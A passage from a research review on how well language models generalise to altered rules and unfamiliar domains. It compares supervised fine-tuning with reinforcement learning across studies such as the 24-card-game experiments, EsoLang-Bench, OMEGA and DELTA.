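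The published errors are consistent with the model reciting familiar procedures instead of applying the altered rules. Under a rule that puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, the model had to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. The expected answer is 3, because the numerator becomes 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2. The model multiplied first and answered 1. Another problem redefined the number of divisors of 12 as the sum (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5, instead of the usual product (2 + 1) × (1 + 1). The model found the correct prime factors, but then multiplied and answered 6.

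The first of these problems is somewhat ambiguous, since a person might reasonably read 3x as a single quantity that the new order of operations does not break up. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Flaws at that rate could explain only a small part of a roughly 30-point drop. But a few published examples do not establish how many of the remaining errors came from applying the old rules, and the altered problems may also be harder than the originals.

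The experiment also does not show that RL caused the failure. Chen and colleagues do not report how the same models scored on the altered problems before RL. They also did not train a model on one version of a rule and test it on another, as other researchers did in 2025 with a card game whose face cards change value. Their conclusion is about benchmarks. The 7B model scored 74.0% on the ordinary test whether it was trained on the test questions themselves or on separate questions. A standard test with unseen questions therefore could not distinguish a model that had practised similar problems from one that had practised the same problems, whereas the altered problems exposed a weakness in both model sizes.

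In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained each model with RL on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five progressively less similar sets. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Each set contained only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems. The steady decline in gains across the five sets is better evidence than that loss.

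### Meanings defined only in the prompt

In the tests so far, the prompt states the new rule in words. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) instead required models to work out a structure from examples and then use it for a second purpose.

The experimenters place unrelated words on a hidden grid or line, with a new arrangement each time. For a grid, the prompt contains a long walk from word to neighbouring word. For a line, it lists pairs of neighbours. If one column of the grid reads lamp, river, coat from top to bottom, the walk will often go from lamp to river and from river to coat, but never directly from lamp to coat. The prompt then gives pairs of words that follow some rule, such as "two squares down", and a new word whose partner the model must find. Given "lamp", the model should answer "coat". The words'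 usual meanings don't help, because only their positions in the grid matter.

Lepori and colleagues first studied four open models with between 4 billion and 27 billion weights: three of Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. A model represents each word internally as a long list of numbers. As the walk went on, the lists for neighbouring words generally became more alike, until the distances between them reflected the layout of the grid, so the models had in some sense learned the map. They could also continue the walk correctly if it was already part of their own reply. When the same walk appeared in the user's message and they had to continue it in a new reply, they did much worse, although their internal map was just as accurate.

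These models got only about 40% right on the word-pair task with a four-by-four grid, whether the rule moved one square or two. Choosing a word that had appeared next to the given one would score about 33% on the one-square rule. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so those models could often learn the rule from the examples once they had the map in writing. Lepori and colleagues describe the internal map as "inert", meaning that the model contains it but cannot use it for the new task.

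They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller versions of each, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Some of these models did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models reached the maximum score once the prompt stated the layout. When asked separately what structure lay behind a walk on a grid, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though they could be marked correct without putting the words in the right places. The models had no trouble applying the rule to a map they could read, so the main difficulty was working out a usable map. All of these models date from 2025, so the result does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

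### Known problems in obscure languages

Programming allows a cleaner change of domain, because the same problem can be set in a language that a model uses well and in one that it has rarely seen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) poses 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, to be solved in five languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and raise or lower the number in a cell by one. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A Shakespeare program is written as a play. GitHub listed 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

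The goal and the algorithm are the same in every language, but the notation and basic operations are new. A program must produce the correct output on six hidden tests. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In each of the five obscure languages, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems with the language's full documentation in the prompt. Three worked examples added less than one percentage point on average. The best result in an obscure language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid. That result allowed up to five rounds of correction based on the program's actual output. All the problems solved in the obscure languages were among the 20 easiest.

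*EsoLang-Bench* argued in an earlier abstract that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect memorisation rather than reasoning. Early results from coding agents, which can run programs and edit files, did little to challenge this claim, since their best score on the EsoLang-Bench website was 13.8%, in Brainfuck. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents a lasting workspace, unlimited local test runs and three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 then solved almost all the problems at the same reasoning setting as before.

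| Language | GPT-5.4, documentation only | GPT-5.4, up to five rounds of feedback | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the generator when it failed. The prompt had not suggested this strategy. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 bytes of code, which passed every test. The generator could name each memory cell and reuse working pieces of code, whereas a person or model writing Brainfuck directly has to remember what every cell contains.

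When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29 out of 80, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. The models' success had therefore depended heavily on converting an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved more than a third of the problems, compared with 2.5% when it had only the documentation. The earlier low scores measured what a model could write with little or no chance to test its code, and they greatly underestimated what it could learn about a language by experimenting.

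Weaker agents did not benefit in the same way. The open model Kimi K2.5 averaged 11% over the four languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 25% and GPT-5.4 mini 33%. All six agents had scored between 73% and 80% on a standard test of repairing Python projects, so their results on familiar work did little to predict these differences. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found a link between performance on ordinary and altered tasks. Written advice to use a generator hardly helped the weaker agents. A library of working generator code, with no solutions to the test problems, raised the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but left Haiku 4.5 at 7. The middle-ranking agents could evidently use the strategy when given the tools for it, but could not build those tools themselves.

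Sharma and colleagues do not claim the languages were entirely new to these models, since the companies do not disclose their training data. The problems are also standard exercises. The result is strong evidence that a frontier model with tools can apply known algorithms in a little-known notation, but weaker evidence about problems for which the model knows no algorithm.

### Questions with no single right answer

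Outside mathematics and programming, changing one condition can have many kinds of consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions about science, history and society. One premise is that smartphones were never widely adopted. A good answer has to keep to the premise and explain how each consequence follows, but good answers can reach different conclusions.

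A second language model, GPT-5.4, scores each answer in two ways. It breaks the answer into claims and causal links and measures the share of links that the answer supports. It also marks the answer against a list of requirements for that question, and the final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 came first of six leading models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the lowest of the six scored 52.0. Four smaller models scored between 40.8 and 44.4. The six leading models scored far higher on two older tests of counterfactual reasoning with fixed answers, with 90% to 93% on one and 77% to 86% on the other.

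The benchmark measures the quality of explanations and reports no score for human answers, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6 does not mean that it got a third of the questions wrong. The scoring seems fairly sound. It agreed well with human markers, though less well than they agreed with one another, and Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from another company, ranked the six models in the same order.

The types of error are more direct evidence about recitation. Among answers that scored below 60, GPT-5.5 departed from the premise in 14.5% of cases, and the other five models did so in 30% to 39%. Missing or unsupported causal links were more common in every model, affecting 49% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 60% to 70% of the others'. The models therefore sometimes returned to the real world, the equivalent of answering 14 when addition comes first, but more often they accepted the altered premise and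 failed to explain properly what would follow from it.

### Right once and right every time

Most of these tests report a model's average success rate, which can hide questions that the model gets right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in 18 models, most of them released after July 2026. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One, for example, involves counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the names, wording or layout change but the reasoning stays the same.

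The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The 86% average is higher because the errors cluster in a minority of families.

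The models compare less badly with people than the title suggests. Four people each tried the original question in every family and were right 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four could answer. Nobody measured how consistently one person would answer the same question and its variants. The selection of questions also put the models at a disadvantage, because every original question had caused at least one error in a group of earlier models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

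Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Only a few families resemble the altered-rule tests, including eight in which the model must manipulate symbols strictly by a rule and ignore their usual meaning. Since the rule stays the same within each family, the benchmark measures how consistently a model applies a rule, not whether it can switch to a new one. An equally strict version of the arithmetic test would pose several problems like 2 + 3 × 4, with addition done first, and give credit only if the model added first every time.

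## Fine-tuning on one rule and testing on another, 2025

Tests that alter a rule in the prompt show what a finished model can do, but not which part of its training made it flexible or rigid. To find that out, experimenters have to train a model on one version of a rule and test it on another. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this with a card game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, and their title became a slogan in the debate over how to train language models.

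In the game, the model receives four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt states the values in both cases.

If the hand is 5, 4, K, 7 and the king is worth 10, a correct answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 = 24. If the king is worth 13, the same expression gives 30, and a correct answer is (13 − 5) × (7 − 4) = 24. The goal and the arithmetic operations stay the same, but the model has to read the new value and search again, using a number larger than any used in training.

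Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion weights that accepts text and images. They first used SFT to teach it the answer format. They then trained two copies further with equal amounts of computation, one with more SFT on correct equations and the other with RL. The RL copy had up to five attempts at each hand and received a message after each failure. It earned 5 points for an equation that made 24 and lost between 1 and 3 points for a failure.

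In a second task, the model followed written directions through the streets of a real city. It was trained to turn by naming a compass direction, such as "north", but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Two further tests kept the rules the same and changed only the visual input. A model trained on black suits was tested on red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York was tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

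| What changed in the test | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards in images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Turning words, surroundings in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Turning words, surroundings in images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

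In all six tests, RL raised the score and SFT lowered it. SFT's score on the turning words fell sharply even though the new task was hardly harder than the old one. The directions often contained the word the model needed, as in "turn left to face east". The scores for turning words count single steps, though, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. In the card game, the RL-trained model still failed on 85% of the altered hands.

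Part of RL's advantage came from the five attempts. With the same total computation, training with ten attempts per hand added 5.99 points on the altered rule, while training with one added 0.48. RL also needed a suitable starting point. It failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, because the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not reward. It failed again when they started from a model that had received far too much SFT.

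To test whether the training examples had caused the memorisation, the researchers repeated SFT with records that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. The model still got worse on the altered rule, and they attributed the memorisation to SFT itself. However, only the attempts varied between these records, and the face cards were worth 10 in all of them.

### An instruction that never varied

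Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to that constant instruction. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' examples, which gave answers without reasoning. Llama scored 71% when the face cards counted as 10, and 0% when they all counted as 5 or all as 7. The training hands contained every number from 1 to 10, so unfamiliar arithmetic cannot explain the zeros.

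In a condition called "Fake", the prompt announced altered card values but the scorer still counted face cards as 10, so a player who followed the prompt would fail. Llama scored 0.68, almost as high as under the trained rule, which shows that it could still play the game but was not using the card values in the prompt. Given the hand above, a model like this would answer (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 even though the prompt says the king is worth 13.

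That sentence had been the same in all 10,000 examples, so the models could ignore it and still answer correctly. "A king is worth what the prompt says" and "a king is worth 10" gave identical answers throughout training, just as going to the coin and going to the end of the level had the same result in CoinRun's training levels. Early in SFT the models usually applied the altered values correctly, but further training removed this ability.

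Qwen fits this account less well. It scored only 0.01 in the card game's Fake condition, so it was not simply playing by the old rule, but it scored only 0.23 when face cards counted as 5, compared with 0.61 when they counted as 10. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both models behaved as the account predicts. When Lin and colleagues renamed the four moves, for example using 1 for "up", both models scored zero, but each scored at least 0.90 when the scorer accepted the old names.

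Lin and colleagues then changed the training data in two ways. In some runs, they varied the values of the face cards, using 8 for all three, for example, or 7, 8 and 9, and always stated these values in the prompt. In others, they included worked reasoning before the answer in the examples. The results for Llama separate two problems that the original test had combined.

| Llama's training | Face cards at 10 | Face cards at 5 | Face cards at 11, 12, 13 | Fake |
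|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| SFT, answers only, varied card values | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied card values | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| RL | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Varying the card values in training made the model use the instruction, but it still could not handle numbers above 10. Training on worked reasoning largely solved both problems in the card game but was not enough in Sokoban. There, Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.43 on renamed moves with worked reasoning alone, and at least 0.95 once the training also varied the names. Another proposed remedy, a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values, helped much less. With face cards counted as 5, Llama's best score under this penalty was 0.18, and that run scored only 0.34 under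 the trained rule.

The altered rule may not be new to a model that has practised with several sets of card values. The value 5 was new, but the model had learned that card values can change, much as Lampinen and McClelland's network had practised losing at other games before it had to lose at poker. The designers also had to know in advance which part of the prompt would change.

The source of the worked reasoning complicates the comparison between SFT and RL. Lin and colleagues trained another model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, on the same games with RL, then collected its correct solutions for SFT. SFT therefore copied the output of a model trained with RL. The RL runs in turn began with ten steps of SFT on worked reasoning, so neither method was tested alone. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) with the best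 average over tests that included the altered rules, so a developer without those tests would not know when to stop training.

### Restoring what fine-tuning removed

Two months before that reply, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, asked whether RL gives a model a new ability or restores one that SFT took away. They followed two models through SFT and then RL, measuring accuracy in the card game with face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13.

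| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Accuracy on the altered rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy on the trained rule kept rising. RL recovered three quarters of the accuracy Llama had lost on the altered rule and nearly all of what Qwen had lost, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the trained rule. Jin and colleagues concluded that RL mainly restores what SFT has damaged. Chu and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they compared the model after RL with the model just before RL, not with the best earlier checkpoint. Other tests are needed to determine whether RL can also produce strategies that a model never used before.

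The differences are small in absolute terms. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study with the same first author, used 234 test hands. On a test of that size, Qwen's fall and recovery are six hands each. Chu and colleagues' gain from RL, from 11.5% to 15.0%, would be eight hands, which chance could easily produce. Their fall to 3.4% under SFT would be 19 hands, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also favours lucky scores, so the model's true accuracy at the early peak was probably a little lower than its score.

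The fuller study started RL from many points along the SFT run. Three of the 16 starting points for Qwen show how much the results depend on where RL begins.

| SFT checkpoint | Trained rule, before RL | Altered rule, before RL | Altered rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09% | 19.67% | 16.67% |
| 800 | 46.58% | 14.10% | 19.67% |
| 1500 | 61.11% | 14.10% | 7.69% |

Checkpoints 800 and 1500 had the same score on the altered rule before RL, which then raised the score of checkpoint 800 and lowered that of checkpoint 1500. Jin, Luan and colleagues suggest that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures. In their Llama runs, it helped when the model got roughly 40% to 80% of hands right under the trained rule. Qwen's checkpoint 1500 was inside that range and still got worse, so the balance of rewards cannot be the whole explanation. No checkpoint scored higher after RL than the 19.67%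 that Qwen had reached early in SFT.

They also found that for a while after Llama had mastered the answer format, it became worse at converting face cards to their new values but better at finding an equation once it had the right numbers. At first the improvement outweighed the decline, so accuracy on the altered rule rose. This matches the distinction Lin and colleagues drew between reading the instruction and doing the arithmetic.

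One possible reason for SFT's damage is that many hands have several solutions. With an ace, 3, 6 and a king worth 10, both (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) and (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 make 24. SFT makes the equation in its training data more probable and the other less probable, whereas RL rewards both.

In their earlier paper, Jin, Lv and colleagues also looked for the damage in the weights. They split each table of weights into directions and a strength for each. Fine-tuning hardly changed the strengths but rotated the directions. When the researchers replaced the RL-trained Llama's directions with those it had after SFT, its accuracy on the altered rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6%.

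All these card experiments changed a rule but kept the goal of 24, although Chu and colleagues' software accepts any positive whole number as the target. The fuller study came closer to a change of goal with a task about matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. It trained models to find a matrix's rank, the number of independent rows, and tested them on finding its determinant, a different quantity. As in the card game, RL did better than the final SFT checkpoint but worse than the best earlier one.

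### Training method and training data

The 2025 experiments show that SFT on bare answers under one fixed rule can destroy a model's ability to follow a different rule, even when the prompt states it. Imitation does not have to cause this failure, because Lin and colleagues used the same SFT objective with better examples and got a model that adapted. It is harder to say how much the training method matters once the data are good, because switching from SFT to RL also changes the data. In RL, the model generates its own training answers, many for each question.

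In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to equalise the data used for RL and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas, such as science and planning, so the domain changed but no stated rule did. RL raised the average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL with one correct answer per question, but came close with as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000. When the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match RL's total, SFT did as well as RL or better, perhaps because wrong answers often contain sound steps. In the best mixture, 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model, so SFT again depended on RL for its training data.

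Some of the gap in that study may come from the format of the answers. On one multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and a model trained by SFT on another model's answers 1.1%. Random guessing would score far above 1.1%, which suggests that the scorer could not parse the SFT model's answers and that its score is weak evidence of what it knew.

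In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Countdown, a game much like the 24 game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on 20,000 worked solutions raised Qwen3-14B's score on a mathematics competition from 14.7% to 41.7%, on a science test from 44.1% to 53.0% and on programming from 37.5% to 43.8%. Its score for following instructions fell slightly, from 64.2% to 61.3%. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, gained almost nothing in mathematics from the same examples. Ren and colleagues think methods such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end carried over, provided the model knew enough mathematics to use them.

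When Ren and colleagues trained a model on worked mathematics solutions, its scores in several other areas fell at first and then rose above their starting level over eight passes through the same examples. In the 2025 card experiments, by contrast, accuracy on the altered rule peaked early and then declined. The most likely reason is that the card examples contained only short answers, which a model can fit without learning a method. However, models trained on the long solutions also became much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

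Training on worked reasoning does not always let SFT match RL. In *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a study of inferring the best explanation for a set of facts, SFT used machine-written reasoning for the same pool of tasks as RL. RL did better on every held-out task with one model and on 9 of 11 with another. Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the training method matters. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found little difference between SFT and RL after light training, but heavier SFT overwrote parts of the network that the model had used for earlier tasks, while RL preserved more of them.

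The choice of examples can still outweigh that advantage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) found that removing the hardest examples from the SFT data helped models that handle both images and text perform better on unfamiliar inputs. When the remaining examples included worked reasoning, SFT improved the models' reasoning more than RL did. Bugs in training code have also skewed comparisons. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), they made some newer training methods appear to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, which came out ahead once researchers fixed the bugs.

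## Whether training produces strategies that transfer, 2025 to 2026

The card-game experiments of 2025 did not settle whether RL can give a model a new strategy. Some researchers argue that RL only sharpens a model, making it use its existing good strategies more often. Others argue that RL can produce strategies the original model would almost never have found. If RL only sharpens, a model facing a new goal can use only the methods it learned before RL, however much RL it receives.

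### Success in one attempt and in many

Both sides rely on a measure called pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Averaging this chance, called pass@K for K attempts, over a set of problems estimates what share of them the model can solve at all.

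Training can raise this measure at small K and lower it at large K. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes those rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model averages 96% and the RL-trained model only 50%. The RL-trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

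Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better on single attempts in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts, K, reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at K = 128. The base models could also already produce the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. They found that distillation (SFT on a stronger model's answers) did add new patterns of reasoning, which fits poorly with the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

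A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level questions that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

But a fall in the total number of problems solved at large K can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After RL, the model solved some of them but no longer solved some others that the base model could. Some of the gains could be due to chance, because a model with a 1 in 500 chance of success on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Stronger evidence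 comes from a second experiment, in which restricting the training updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion weights through 13 stages of RL on school mathematics. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but this measure started so high that it had little room to show new ability. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage. This is better evidence than the scores that RL sharpened existing abilities rather than adding new ones, though it comes from only one small model on easy problems.

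### Harder problems, combined skills and changed strategies

Solving more problems of one kind does not show that a method transfers to another. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, tested transfer in mathematics with 40 problem generators, programs that produce any number of problems of one type along with their answers. They built matched training and test sets for three kinds of novelty, which they adapted from Margaret Boden's theory of creativity:

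- **Harder instances:** the model trains on counting rectangles in an 8-sided figure, for example, and is tested on a 12-sided one.
- **Combined skills:** the model practises two skills separately, then meets problems that require both.
- **Changed strategy:** the test problems resemble the training problems, but the practised method fails or becomes impractically slow.

A word-counting problem illustrates the change of strategy. In training, the model has to count the different five-letter words it can spell from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural method is to count case by case, which gives 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n that can be spelled from the letters a, b and c, each available n − 1 times. Dividing the n places among the three letters gives 18 cases for n = 5 and 228 for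 n = 20.

It is quicker to count all the words and subtract the impossible ones. Each place can hold any of three letters, so there are 3ⁿ words. The limited supply of letters rules out only the three words that repeat one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when n = 5. The rules of counting and the goal of a correct answer are the same as in training, but the best method is different.

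Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 1,000 problems at a time. The gains carried over to harder problems, but unevenly. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at the trained difficulty and by 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained difficulty and by 8 on harder problems. The gains also faded as problems became harder. After training on the four easiest levels of a task about common factors, the model solved 3% of problems at the fifth level, the same as before training.

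Reinforcement learning (RL) improved accuracy much less on problems that combined two practised skills than on the individual skills. Accuracy on one polygon task rose from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points, but accuracy on combined problems usually rose by about 6 points or not at all. The largest gain in a follow-up test was 15 points, for a pair of closely related skills. Replacing either skill with a similar one made the gain much smaller.

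On problems that required a changed strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. One setting gained 10 points, but the model was still using the ordinary method, which happened to work on the simplest test problems. In a task about the rank of a matrix, the base model solved 70% of the changed-strategy problems. RL raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the changed-strategy problems by 30 points, apparently because the practised method displaced one that the model could already use.

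These near-zero gains may partly reflect the choice of problems. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tested another model, with about 7 billion weights, on 100 of OMEGA's changed-strategy problems. The base model could solve 42 of them, and no version of the model could solve 34 others. Any benefit from RL could therefore appear on only about 24 problems.

Later models have higher overall scores on OMEGA. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, gives 50.6 for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model and 53.4 for its successor, Olmo 3.1. Qwen 3 VL, a similarly sized open model, scored 50.8. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which is designed to answer without long reasoning, scored 42.2. These scores combine all three kinds of novelty, so they do not show whether models have improved on problems that require a changed strategy. The leading companies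 do not appear to have published OMEGA scores for their 2026 models, some of which have solved open mathematical problems. The 2025 results come from RL on a small model, so they are not evidence of what the best current systems can do.

Sun and colleagues suspected that a model needs to see varied strategies before RL can build on them. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) supports this. It compared SFT on two sets of 50,000 correct OMEGA solutions, one chosen for variety and the other for similarity. On held-out problems, Olmo 3 7B reached a pass@64 of 45.4% with the varied set and 39.4% with the similar one.

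### Learning a skill from zero successes

Most of these experiments use an RL method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. With an all-or-nothing reward, failed attempts all score the same, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

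Three months after OMEGA, a team with the same lead author found a way around this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of programming problems that includes a text version of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game. The player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. One kind of component reads and removes the first colour, then routes the robot based on that colour. Another adds a colour to the end. In one family of problems, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming notation and the problems, so the model could not have seen either in its training data.

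The base model, Qwen3-4B, failed all of its attempts at the 100 test problems (a pass@128 of zero). With at least 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary RL made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.

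Partial credit had still changed the model enough for ordinary RL to work. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The long wait is unsurprising because each step involved 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 1 in 10,000 the model would solve a problem about once every 13 steps.

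This is strong evidence that RL can train a model to solve problems well beyond what its base version could solve in any practical number of attempts. It may also explain why Yue and colleagues saw no such effect, since all-or-nothing rewards failed here too. Even with partial credit, the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero on a harder Manufactoria family.

Practice on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if those problems were related to the target. A model that first practised matching colour patterns went on to master the family described above, but one that practised the similarly difficult task of reading the tape as a binary number did not.

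Sun and colleagues measured transfer with a different task, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. Performance again jumped suddenly, at around step 200. The model then solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems, 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones, and less than 10% of the hardest.

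Combined skills transferred much better than in OMEGA. On problems that combined two complications, such as a moving container with gravity, the success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can handle two complications by merging the code for each, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning. It is therefore risky to generalise from either benchmark about whether RL teaches models to combine skills.

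DELTA tested a changed strategy using starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever, and success stayed near zero. A perfectly accurate simulator should handle these cases too, so numerical errors may explain some of the failures. The base model could already solve some of the basic bouncing-ball problems before training, so the experiment does not show how far a skill transfers when the model has learned it from scratch.

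### How many successes RL needs

DELTA shows that the starting success rate matters, but not how high it has to be. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured the rate needed in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written puzzle games, so they knew exactly how often each model had seen a given move.

In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times in five. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. After one failure with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is 21%, so the player should try the key again. After two failures, the probability is 57% (0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²)), and the hammer is the better choice.

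The base models' choices closely followed these probabilities because the players in the training games had chosen the same way. RL made the models more decisive. The probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56% to 77% after two failures and fell from 22% to 10% after one. Most rewarded games had used the key, so the rise after two failures shows that RL did more than strengthen the familiar action.

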